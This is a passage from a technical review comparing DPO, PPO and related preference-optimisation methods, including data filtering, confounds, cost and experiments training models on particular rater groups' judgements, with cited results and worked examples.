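Razin and colleagues tried filtering the data and adding an SFT term to the loss. Their filter kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Without the adjustment, pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score higher, so the filter would favour pairs with long chosen responses. DPO on the filtered pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. The SFT term also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

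A filter this strict would leave 50 of a small forum's 1,000 pairs. The SFT term keeps all 1,000, but a strong SFT term could undo some of what the contrast achieves if the chosen responses are weaker than the model's own, as they were in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

Other methods limit the damage by changing the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the gradient from a rejected response once that response has become very unlikely, because lowering its probability further adds little to preference learning and may reduce the probability of other responses. It also warns that a method with a smaller margin between chosen and rejected responses may better preserve the probability of the chosen one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty used to derive DPO with other measures of distance from the reference model. One resulting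 loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. The theory gives a necessary condition for a loss to resist displacement, but does not prove that the condition is sufficient.

Changes to DPO have not reliably produced better models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison from the same year in which none of 20 variants beat the original DPO after correction for multiple tests.

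### What makes a pair informative about a group

In a good pair for group training, the two responses differ clearly on something the group cares about and match in length, fluency and topic. The table shows two pairs for the question about the fall of Rome, with the marks that members of r/AskHistorians might give.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | "As Peter Heather argues in *The Fall of the Roman Empire*, losing Carthage in 439 cost the western army much of its pay." | "As many writers on the period have argued over the years, losing Carthage in 439 cost the western army much of its pay." |
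| Confounded | Four polished paragraphs that cite a historian for each claim | "barbarians lol, plus lead in the pipes" |

The replies in the informative pair differ mainly in whether they name a source. Those in the confounded pair also differ in length, polish, tone and explanation, and a model trained on many confounded pairs could learn any of these differences. Most forums would prefer the first reply, so we learn little about r/AskHistorians in particular from the choice. The introductory example, which compares four cited paragraphs with one lively paragraph, is partly confounded too.

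DPO can greatly amplify a confound. Pan and colleagues derive a formula for its ideal policy when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws. The policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by

(p_w / p_l)^(1/β),

where p_w and p_l are the response's frequencies among the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the responses to a prompt are either long or short and do not otherwise differ. If 60% of the chosen ones and 40% of the rejected ones are long, the ratio is 1.5 for long responses and 0.67 for short ones. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy raises the odds of a long response by a factor of (1.5/0.67)^10, or about 3,300. Real training normally stops well before this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

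Not every pair has to match perfectly. If the cited reply is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the effect of length roughly cancels over the dataset. Delta learning tolerated similar noise. The size-based labels for the Qwen pairs matched GPT-4o's labels only 80.5% of the time, but training on them worked about as well as training on GPT-4o's labels.

Closely matched pairs risk causing displacement, because responses that share most of their words may also have similar hidden embeddings. In the refusal experiments, the pairs least likely to cause displacement had one refusal and one harmful answer. The equivalent for a forum is a pair in which one reply follows an important rule and the other breaks it. If both replies follow the rule, it may be safer to discard the pair or use the chosen reply for SFT. Researchers should also track the chosen replies' log-probability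 during training, since the margin can grow even when it falls.

Confounds such as length can remain when two groups' models are trained on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels swapped, as Zhao, Xiao and colleagues did for Democrats and Republicans. If the responses that take one party's stance are usually longer, one model learns to write longer responses and the other shorter ones, and a researcher comparing them could mistake this for a political difference. To check for this, the researcher can hold out pairs in which the response that fits the group is shorter. The model should still rank that response first if it has learned the group's preference, but will tend to pick the longer one if it has learned length instead.

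## Algorithm comparisons: direct optimisation against reinforcement learning

In theory, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, and either can do better when those conditions fail. Since 2023, researchers have trained models both ways on the same preference pairs to see which does better in practice. DPO won the first of these tests and PPO won most later ones, though sometimes by very little.

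### The original tests

Rafailov and colleagues compared direct optimisation with reinforcement learning on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In their most controlled experiment, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference pairs and the true reward, so the researchers could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence.

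DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the true reward, the classifier's score, directly. PPO must have failed to reach the optimum of the RLHF objective. The objective itself can't be at fault, because its optimal policy earns at least as much true reward as any other policy with the same KL divergence.

The second experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two models directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

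The third experiment, on dialogue, compared DPO with a rough substitute for PPO, because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than a base model. For the substitute, they drew 128 responses from an SFT model and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO, applied to a model with 2.8 billion parameters, did about as well or better.

Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's early success partly to a weak reward model, which was trained from GPT-2-large for only three epochs (passes through the data). That may explain why DPO beat ordinary PPO on film reviews, but not why it beat PPO with the true reward.

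### PPO with better settings

A more likely explanation for that result is that PPO is hard to run well. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how much PPO's settings matter on APPS, a set of programming problems. Their SFT model, with 34 billion parameters, solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 made the model worse, reducing this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, which are estimates of how much better each choice turned out than expected, brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

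With these settings, PPO beat DPO in all of Xu and colleagues' main comparisons. On HH-RLHF dialogues with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap was wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. There, they trained models to prefer the safer response, or the more helpful one if both were safe. The table gives scores from evaluation models not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

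| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
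| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO performed poorly when the starting model had been trained on text that differed from the responses in the preference pairs. SFT on safe responses reduced this mismatch and improved results considerably. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe helped further. Removing pairs in which both were safe made the model safer still but much less helpful, presumably because it had been learning helpfulness from those pairs. PPO produced safe responses almost every time without any of these changes.

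On CodeContest, a set of harder programming problems, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO raised this to 22.4%. The DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. PPO had a nearly perfect reward here, since a program can run each answer against test cases. No such check exists for a forum's taste, so the result is probably weak evidence about group-specific models.

### A smaller gap on general benchmarks

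*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B, and the same labelled pairs. The models were scored on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following, on which the SFT model averaged 56.8.

| Source of the pairs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, from votes on answers | 56.7 | 57.3 |
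| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, labelled by a model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, labelled by a model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The difference was statistically significant but small. Ivison and colleagues report two scores for PPO on UltraFeedback, 62.2 and 61.7, from what they describe as the same setup, so repeating a run can apparently change the score by almost as much as changing the algorithm. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

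PPO gained most in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and lost 2.5 points in truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, which may account for the gain in reasoning. These gains would be of little use to a community that wants better answers about Roman history.

The result on AlpacaEval 2, where PPO's win rate was on average 3.4 points higher than DPO's, is more relevant to a group's taste. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and judged the test, so the experiment resembles fitting a model to one group's preferences and then having the same group judge it. When Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for three epochs, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its instruction-following got worse after half an epoch and its school mathematics after one.

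### Why fresh samples help

DPO and PPO differ in several ways, including the loss, the reward model and the source of the responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of the response source by using the IPO loss throughout. The offline policy trained on responses from a fixed dataset. The online policy trained on responses it had just generated, and a preference model trained on the same dataset labelled the preferred response, so both versions relied on the same human judgements.

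On all four datasets, the online version reached higher peak performance and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The gap was largest for summarisation and for helpfulness in dialogue. In both versions, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the data or in the preference model. Only the offline results came from a search over settings, so better tuning does not explain the online version's advantage.

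Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. Neither a wider variety of responses nor higher-quality responses could account for it alone, and larger policies did not remove it. Offline policies were more accurate than online ones at picking the better response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses.

In Result B of the earlier worked example, the model ranks the pair correctly but has moved probability to text that nobody has judged. Online training would sample some of that text and make it less likely if the preference model gave it a low score.

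Using responses similar to those the SFT model would write was the one change to the data that reliably helped offline training. This imitates the first stage of online training. A small community could do the same by sampling two replies from the model it means to train and asking members to choose between them, instead of reusing old forum posts. This doesn't increase the number of judgements needed, but the community would have to collect new ones.

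On-policy sampling should matter more for some groups than for others. Ivison and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fahim Tajwar and colleagues, which found that it is important when the best responses are far from what the base model usually writes. A general model's usual output may already be close to footnoted history but far from the conventions of an obscure hobby forum.

These experiments used older models, and Tang and colleagues caution that stronger ones might behave differently. Errors in the preference model's picture of the group would also affect online training, since that model labels every new pair.

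### How much of the gap online DPO closes

DPO can use a fixed dataset or responses generated during training. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of responses, a reward model or a person picks the better response in each pair, and DPO trains on the results. The cycle then repeats with the latest policy as the reference model. Fully online DPO generates and labels new pairs continuously.

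Xu and colleagues tested iterative DPO with a learned reward model as the labeller. On SafeRLHF, the share of safe responses rose from 86.7% after one round to 99.9% after three, slightly above PPO's 99.5%. But helpfulness hardly improved, ending at −2.96 against 1.69 for PPO. On HH-RLHF, DPO scored 0.611 on a separate reward model, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so iteration closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 36% of its comparisons with iterative DPO and lost 28%.

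Iterative DPO did not match PPO in programming. On APPS, it failed to improve on the SFT model at any of three sizes, even though test cases supplied almost perfect labels. At 34 billion parameters, iterative DPO solved 34.2% of introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for SFT and 44.4% for PPO.

The theory of Shi and colleagues allows for this, since fresh pairs may not help DPO catch up when the policy cannot express the ideal behaviour. But online DPO can also outperform RLHF when the reward model and the policy have the same limitations. This is because RLHF fits the reward model before it is known which responses the policy will eventually write, while online DPO keeps learning from the responses the policy currently writes.

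Shi and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) mostly match the theory. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO won when the policy was fully trainable but only the last layers of the reward model could be trained. It also won when both models were restricted, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

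A LoRA adapter restricts the policy, which would favour RLHF, but a reward model trained on a few hundred judgements from one forum may well be poor, which would favour DPO. The theory therefore doesn't establish which method is generally better for small groups. The best guide is probably the reward model's accuracy on held-out judgements. If the reward model predicts members' choices no better than DPO's implicit reward does, there is little reason to use PPO.

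### When judging is easier than writing

Online training succeeds even though labelling fresh responses with a reward model adds no information about people's preferences beyond the pairs the reward model learned from. In 2025, Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed that this works because judging a response is often easier than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then uses computing power to turn that judgement into a policy. Shi and colleagues build on this explanation.

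Suppose that members of r/AskHistorians give a reply a reward of 1 if it names a source and 0 if it doesn't, and that β is 1. A reward model has only to recognise a named source. The policy also has to learn which earlier words tend to lead to one. Suppose that when the reference model opens a reply with "As", it goes on to name a source half the time, but when it opens with "The", it does so only 5% of the time. The value of an opening is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over the ways the reference model might continue:

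- for "As", log(0.5 × e + 0.5) = 0.62
- for "The", log(0.05 × e + 0.95) = 0.08

The ideal policy therefore multiplies the odds of "As" against "The" by exp(0.62 − 0.08), or about 1.7, although neither word earns any reward. Every possible word has such a value at every step, and DPO has to estimate these values from preference pairs. PPO can find them by generating and scoring replies, which requires computation but no further judgements from members.

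In Shi and colleagues' two-token task, DPO needs more preference pairs than a reward model does because only a few features affect the reward, while the values the policy must learn can depend on all of them.

Real preferences may depend on more than the 1% of features in the earlier example. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an effective reward model can rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, the same formulas then reduce the reward model's advantage from about 14 times to between two and three and a half times. That could still matter to a forum with 1,000 pairs, since DPO might need 2,000 or more to do as well, but the proof covers only two-token responses.

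Shi and colleagues also trained reward models and DPO models on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has labels for both overall quality and safety. All the models fitted at least 85% of their training pairs. The fewer the pairs, the more clearly the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. The experiment used GPT-2-large and tested only the rewards, not text from policies trained on them. Shi and colleagues also cite a later comparison by Razin and colleagues on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO again learned the reward less well.

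The reward model's advantage over DPO should shrink if group members' reactions depend on subtle details of tone throughout a reply, because the reward model may then need about as many judgements as DPO.

### Current use

In 2024, Xu and colleagues wrote that the most successful commercial systems, ChatGPT and Claude, had been trained with PPO, while DPO often led academic benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues listed Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and Tülu 2 among the strong open models trained with DPO.

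Developers now often use both DPO and reinforcement learning. In the published recipes for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, DPO follows SFT, and reinforcement learning comes last, on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answers. This use of reinforcement learning fits the comparisons above, in which PPO's largest gains were on tasks with checkable answers.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, describe DPO as a standard method that developers have widely adopted for production-scale models. They add that OpenAI's fine-tuning service supports it for the 2025 GPT-4.1 series. A community without hardware could therefore train a model by uploading preference pairs. This would reveal its members' choices to OpenAI, and Jiang and colleagues warn that choices on political or ethical prompts can expose a person's beliefs or group membership.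 Their variant of DPO adds calibrated randomness to the loss so that the trained model reveals less about any one choice. It worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### The cost of ten group-specific models

PPO normally keeps four networks in memory, whereas DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Because DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store two numbers for each pair of responses, and then train with only the policy in memory. If two groups judged the same responses, the developer can reuse the stored numbers for both, even where the groups chose differently.

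The table estimates the resources needed for ten models, using Ivison and colleagues' figures for 13 billion parameters and about 60,000 pairs. The memory figures assume that all the models are the same size and use two bytes per parameter. They exclude the memory that training needs for gradients and the optimiser.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory during a run | 4 | 2, or 1 with stored reference probabilities |
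| Memory for their weights | 104 GB | 52 GB, or 26 GB |
| Time for one group | 70 to 82 hours, including 10 for the reward model | 9 hours |
| Time for ten groups, one after another | 700 to 820 hours | 90 hours |

Ivison and colleagues used a cluster of 128 or 256 of Google's TPU chips and did not set out to measure relative compute use precisely. Most groups would have far fewer pairs and would train adapters instead of whole models, so their training times would be much shorter. Adapters also reduce the difference in memory, since a single frozen base model can fill several of the four roles with different adapters attached.

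Generating text took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. Generating responses in larger batches cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, only 0.1 points above DPO's score on the same data. Researchers have also compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimisation on ratings from demographic groups. This method does not need a value model, but it still has to generate responses during training.

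Reinforcement learning takes more resources, but it gives a developer a reward model for each group that remains useful after the run. The reward model can score responses from a new base model, so the community does not have to collect judgements again whenever the old model becomes obsolete. It can also improve answers without policy training. Ivison and colleagues drew 16 responses from their SFT model and kept the one that a 13-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. This raised the average on eight benchmarks by 5.8 points, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 10.3. However, generating each answer this way takes 16 times as much computation.

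A reward model also allows training on prompts that nobody has labelled. PPO with the larger reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 46% to 62%. The smaller reward model did worse on mathematics prompts than on prompts like those in its own training data. A reward model fitted to r/AskHistorians might therefore be poor at predicting which answers about cooking the same people would prefer.

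Training a separate reward model for each group lets a developer change how much weight each group gets without collecting new judgements. MaxMin-RLHF uses several reward models to train one policy to maximise reward for the group it serves worst. A developer could also combine the implicit rewards from DPO models trained separately for each group. However, scoring a response with each DPO model would require both the trained model and its reference model, and the scores would probably be less reliable on new text than those from separate reward models.

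## Experiments with recruited raters: models trained on one group's judgements

Most comparisons of algorithms use preference pairs with no information about who made the choices. To see whether one group's judgements lead to a different model, researchers have to recruit people, record who they are and train on each group's answers separately. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

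### What the raters saw

The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each read five pairs of a prompt and a language model's response, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761 pairs, and rated each response on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 5,475 ratings of each quality and 27,375 in all, with about three raters per response.

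All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections meant to provoke bad answers. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses under five conditions: with no instruction, as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, and with a focus on equality. Responses to the same prompt could therefore express very different values.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, from odds ratios of 0.821 and 1.436, so the gaps in percentage points are smaller. If 50% of women agree that a response is toxic, their odds of agreeing are 1. The odds for otherwise similar men are 0.821, so 0.821/1.821 = 45% of them agree. If 20% of women agree, 17% of men do. For emotional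 awareness, if 50% of White raters agree, 59% of Black raters do.

The abstract also reports that conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.9% higher than liberals did. In the regression tables, 27.9% is the figure for sensitivity, and the figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%.

### From single ratings to preference pairs

DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, but the participants rated responses one at a time. The paper's supplement defines the chosen response as the one participants rated higher on the quality in question and the rejected response as the one rated lower. It does not explain how the researchers paired the responses, or whether both ratings in a pair had to come from the same person.

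Few people can have rated both responses in a pair. Even if the pool contained all five responses to every prompt, only about 2% of raters would get two responses to the same prompt in a random draw of five items. Most pairs would therefore have to compare one person's rating with another's. If a strict rater gave the less toxic response a 4 for toxicity and a lenient rater gave the more toxic one a 2, the more toxic response would be marked as chosen. Such errors tend to average out over thousands of pairs, but a small group may have only a few hundred.

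Converting ratings into preference pairs also discards differences in the overall level of the ratings. If conservatives rated every response one point higher than liberals, both groups would still put any two responses in the same order, and their preference pairs would be identical. The differences in the survey alone therefore can't explain differences between the trained models. The models can differ only if the groups order some responses differently, or if one group's ratings contain more ties or more noise.

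### How far the groups' models differed

Ali and colleagues used DPO to train LoRA adapters for each group on seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all with their usual safety behaviour removed. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the adapted models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The table gives the differences pooled across the seven models.

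| Groups compared | Quality rated and scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus Conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Female minus Male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The first means that about five more responses in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. DPO on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 and lowered toxicity by about 0.24. The political gap is therefore more than half the size of the training effect on emotional awareness, and the gender gap is about a seventh of the effect on toxicity. These comparisons are rough because each group's model had less training data.

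The two groups in each contrast contributed equal numbers of ratings, so the size of the smaller group limited how many could be used. The 138 Black participants could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, which limited each side of the ethnic contrast to that number. The 208 conservatives could supply at most 1,040. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues had at least 13,500 survey-based pairs for each group.

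The p-values probably overstate the certainty of the results because there were so few raters. They account for variation between the seven models and within each model's outputs, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people, and a different 138 Black participants might have produced a different gap. Training models on two groups drawn at random from the participants would show how large a gap can arise by chance. The groups may also differ in ways that equalising the number of ratings doesn't correct. White participants could be American or German, for instance, so the difference between ethnic groups may partly reflect country.

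Ali and colleagues found that the models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and that the models trained on the political and ethnic groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity. They conclude that group feedback affects only the quality people rated.

That conclusion holds only for the gaps between groups. When the researchers trained on all participants' toxicity ratings, emotional awareness rose by 0.068, nearly as much as when they trained on emotional awareness ratings. Training on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.15. The two qualities are clearly linked, but a group gap of 0.035 on one may be too small to produce a detectable gap on the other.

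### One definition for every group

GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same definition of toxicity, which covered rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks, especially towards cultural, racial or gender groups. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with it about 85% of the time. This supports the finding that the groups' models behave differently, but it cannot show that men or women prefer the model trained on their own group's ratings.

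A model with a lower score may still serve its own group just as well. Suppose GPT-4o-mini judges as a liberal would, and finds 50% of the liberal-trained model's responses emotionally aware and 45.1% of the conservative-trained model's. Conservatives in the survey had 1.27 times the odds of calling a response emotionally aware, so they would give that label to about 51% of their own model's responses. Each group would then be about equally satisfied with its model. The paper nevertheless describes the liberal, White and female results as improvements over the other groups' models, which treats one standard as correct for everyone.

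The ratings also concern particular qualities, and people do not always prefer the response they consider least toxic. Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic. A woman might find a blunt reply slightly rude and still choose it because it is more useful. A model trained on her toxicity ratings would learn what she finds rude, which is only part of what she wants from an answer.

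### Disagreement inside the groups

Members of the same group often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity, α ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. An α of 0.38 means that raters disagreed 62% as much as they would have if the ratings had been shuffled at random. The paper reports α only for toxicity, so it is unclear how far liberals or White participants agreed about emotional awareness, the quality used to compare their models.

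A rater's group label therefore predicted their individual ratings poorly. Careless rating may explain some of the disagreement within a group, and a model trained on the group's judgements would average over the rest.

In a separate experiment on all participants' toxicity ratings, Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each lowered toxicity compared with the untrained models. The number of labels is calculated from the size of the survey, before pairing.

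| Ratings used | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The majority vote for each response | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer for each response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is a useful signal, and point out that keeping all the ratings worked 53% better than majority voting. But they did not train the models on equal amounts of data. Raters agreed unanimously on only about 15% of responses, so the full-consensus model had perhaps a twentieth as many labels as the one trained on every rating. Its poor result may be due more to a shortage of data than to the removal of disagreement.

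Averaging, majority voting and picking one rater can be compared more fairly with each other, since each leaves one label per response. Averaging did clearly better than the other two and almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting hardly beat picking one rater, probably because there were three raters and five possible answers. If the raters answer 1, 2 and 5, no answer has a majority and the method picks one of the three at random, whereas averaging uses all three and gives 2.67, which rounds to 3.

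The rating scale mattered less. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the original scale, by 0.225 when the answers were converted to three points, and by 0.198 when they were converted to two. DPO uses only the order of two responses, so a finer scale presumably helps because it produces fewer ties. The two-point version also had less data because it dropped every neutral answer.

For a group with few raters, these results favour averaging detailed ratings over taking a majority vote. However, the evidence is lower toxicity, and a model can become less toxic without matching the people who rated it any better.

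### When the responses are too alike

Raters can only choose between the responses they see. In Ali and colleagues' study, the five instructions gave raters a range of values to judge. Researchers more often sample several responses from one model, or from several models, without asking for variety. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives raters a wide enough range of values.

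They first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. On the prompts used in the main analysis, two responses leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary output of Llama 3.3 70B. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity.

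People varied widely within each country, but the five countries' distributions looked similar. Nationality would therefore be a poor way to define groups for these prompts, even though the same two scales separate countries well in surveys about religion, abortion and national pride.

The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales.

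The other 59% did not necessarily dislike what the models wrote, because the 41% leaves out all cases where participants chose Llama's ordinary response, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Choosing at random among the four options would give 25%. Many people evidently liked the ordinary response, perhaps for its style, even if it did not reflect their values.

The similarity of the models' responses causes more trouble in training. When the researchers sampled four responses to a prompt from one model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. If traditional responses were equally likely for every prompt, about 4% of all responses would be traditional, and a random pair would contain one traditional and one non-traditional response 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7% of the time. About 77 pairs in 1,000 would then give DPO information about a group's attitude to tradition.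 A religious group and a secular one could judge the other 923 pairs identically, and their models would come out much the same.

Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised the share of response sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

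The experiment measured the effect on training using prompts from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of judgements from 1,500 people in many countries. Each prompt had three sets of responses: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the dataset's original responses from 21 models, and varied responses from Llama. A judge based on GPT-4o chose the response that best fitted a given value. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the same judge preferred the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B to the original.

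| Value | DPO, one model's samples | DPO, 21 models' samples | SFT, varied responses | DPO, varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 57.0% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 69.6% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 77.1% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 73.9% | 80.8% |

DPO trained on ordinary samples from one model stayed close to 50% on three of the four values. Using responses from 21 models helped with traditional and survival values, but using varied responses from one model worked much better on all four. Applying DPO after SFT beat SFT alone by 7 to 19 points, so the rejected responses contributed something beyond imitation.

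The judge stood in for people who care about a single value and apply it consistently, so these results are probably a best case for real groups. The same judge chose the training labels and scored the finished models. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn a preference from the data, but it gives little evidence of whether religious or secular users would like the result.

A small community could copy the method with few resources. Before asking members to choose between replies, an organiser can prompt the model for replies that differ on issues where members are thought to disagree with outsiders. Because the organiser decides in advance which differences matter, they may miss one that members would have noticed.

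### DPO against Group Relative Policy Optimisation

Both teams also compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning in which the "group" is a set of responses to one prompt. It samples several responses, gives each a reward, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If four responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.625, so training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely.

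Ali and colleagues trained models with DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) on the same amount of data, combining all participants' ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. The researchers conclude that DPO is the better choice for training on several values at once.

The set-up allows another explanation. The rewards came from the survey. A response earned 1 if the rater strongly disagreed that it was toxic, 0.5 if the rater was neutral, and 0 if the rater strongly agreed. But the algorithm learns from new responses, which no participant had rated, and the paper does not explain how those were rewarded. A reward model or a judge could have supplied the rewards. If the program instead reused the stored rating for every response to a prompt, all the rewards would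 be equal, so none would be above average and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

The paper's test of general knowledge also suggests that Group Relative Policy Optimisation changed the models very little. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, four of the seven models had exactly the same accuracy before and after training, and at least two others moved by no more than 0.2 points. DPO on the same ratings moved accuracy by up to 2.2 points. The small gains may therefore come from a weak reward or too little training, rather than from a limit of the algorithm.

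Zhang and colleagues had a clearer source of rewards. They based each reward on a GPT-4o judge's comparison of a new response with a stored one. The table gives win rates against the original models for models trained on varied responses.

| Value | DPO, 8B | Group Relative Policy Optimisation, 8B | DPO, 70B | Group Relative Policy Optimisation, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 70.1% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 54.6% |
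| Traditional | 81.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| Self-expression | 95.8% | 87.7% | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| Survival | 80.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 88.4% |

The methods were about level on traditional and survival values, and DPO led on secular-rational and self-expression values. Its largest leads came on the 70-billion-parameter model. There, the researchers set the KL penalty for Group Relative Policy Optimisation at 0.4 for the two values where DPO led and 0.05 for the others, adjusting it in each case to stop the model from collapsing into useless text. The stronger penalty probably explains part of the gap. On the smaller model the penalty was 0.1 for all four values, and DPO still led by 6 and 8 points.

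Reinforcement learning arguably had an advantage here because the judge used in the final test also scored new responses during training, whereas DPO was trained only on that judge's choices between fixed responses. A real community can't score thousands of new responses during training, so a reward model would have to score them instead.

Neither experiment compared DPO with PPO on group data. Ali and colleagues left PPO for future work, and Zhang and colleagues did not include it among their four methods. PPO uses a value network, so results from a method that compares a handful of samples instead may not apply to it. The two studies give some reason to try DPO first for a group with a few hundred ratings, since it did well in both and took 1 to 4 hours in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 5 to 10 for the alternative.

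### Asking a group to judge its own model

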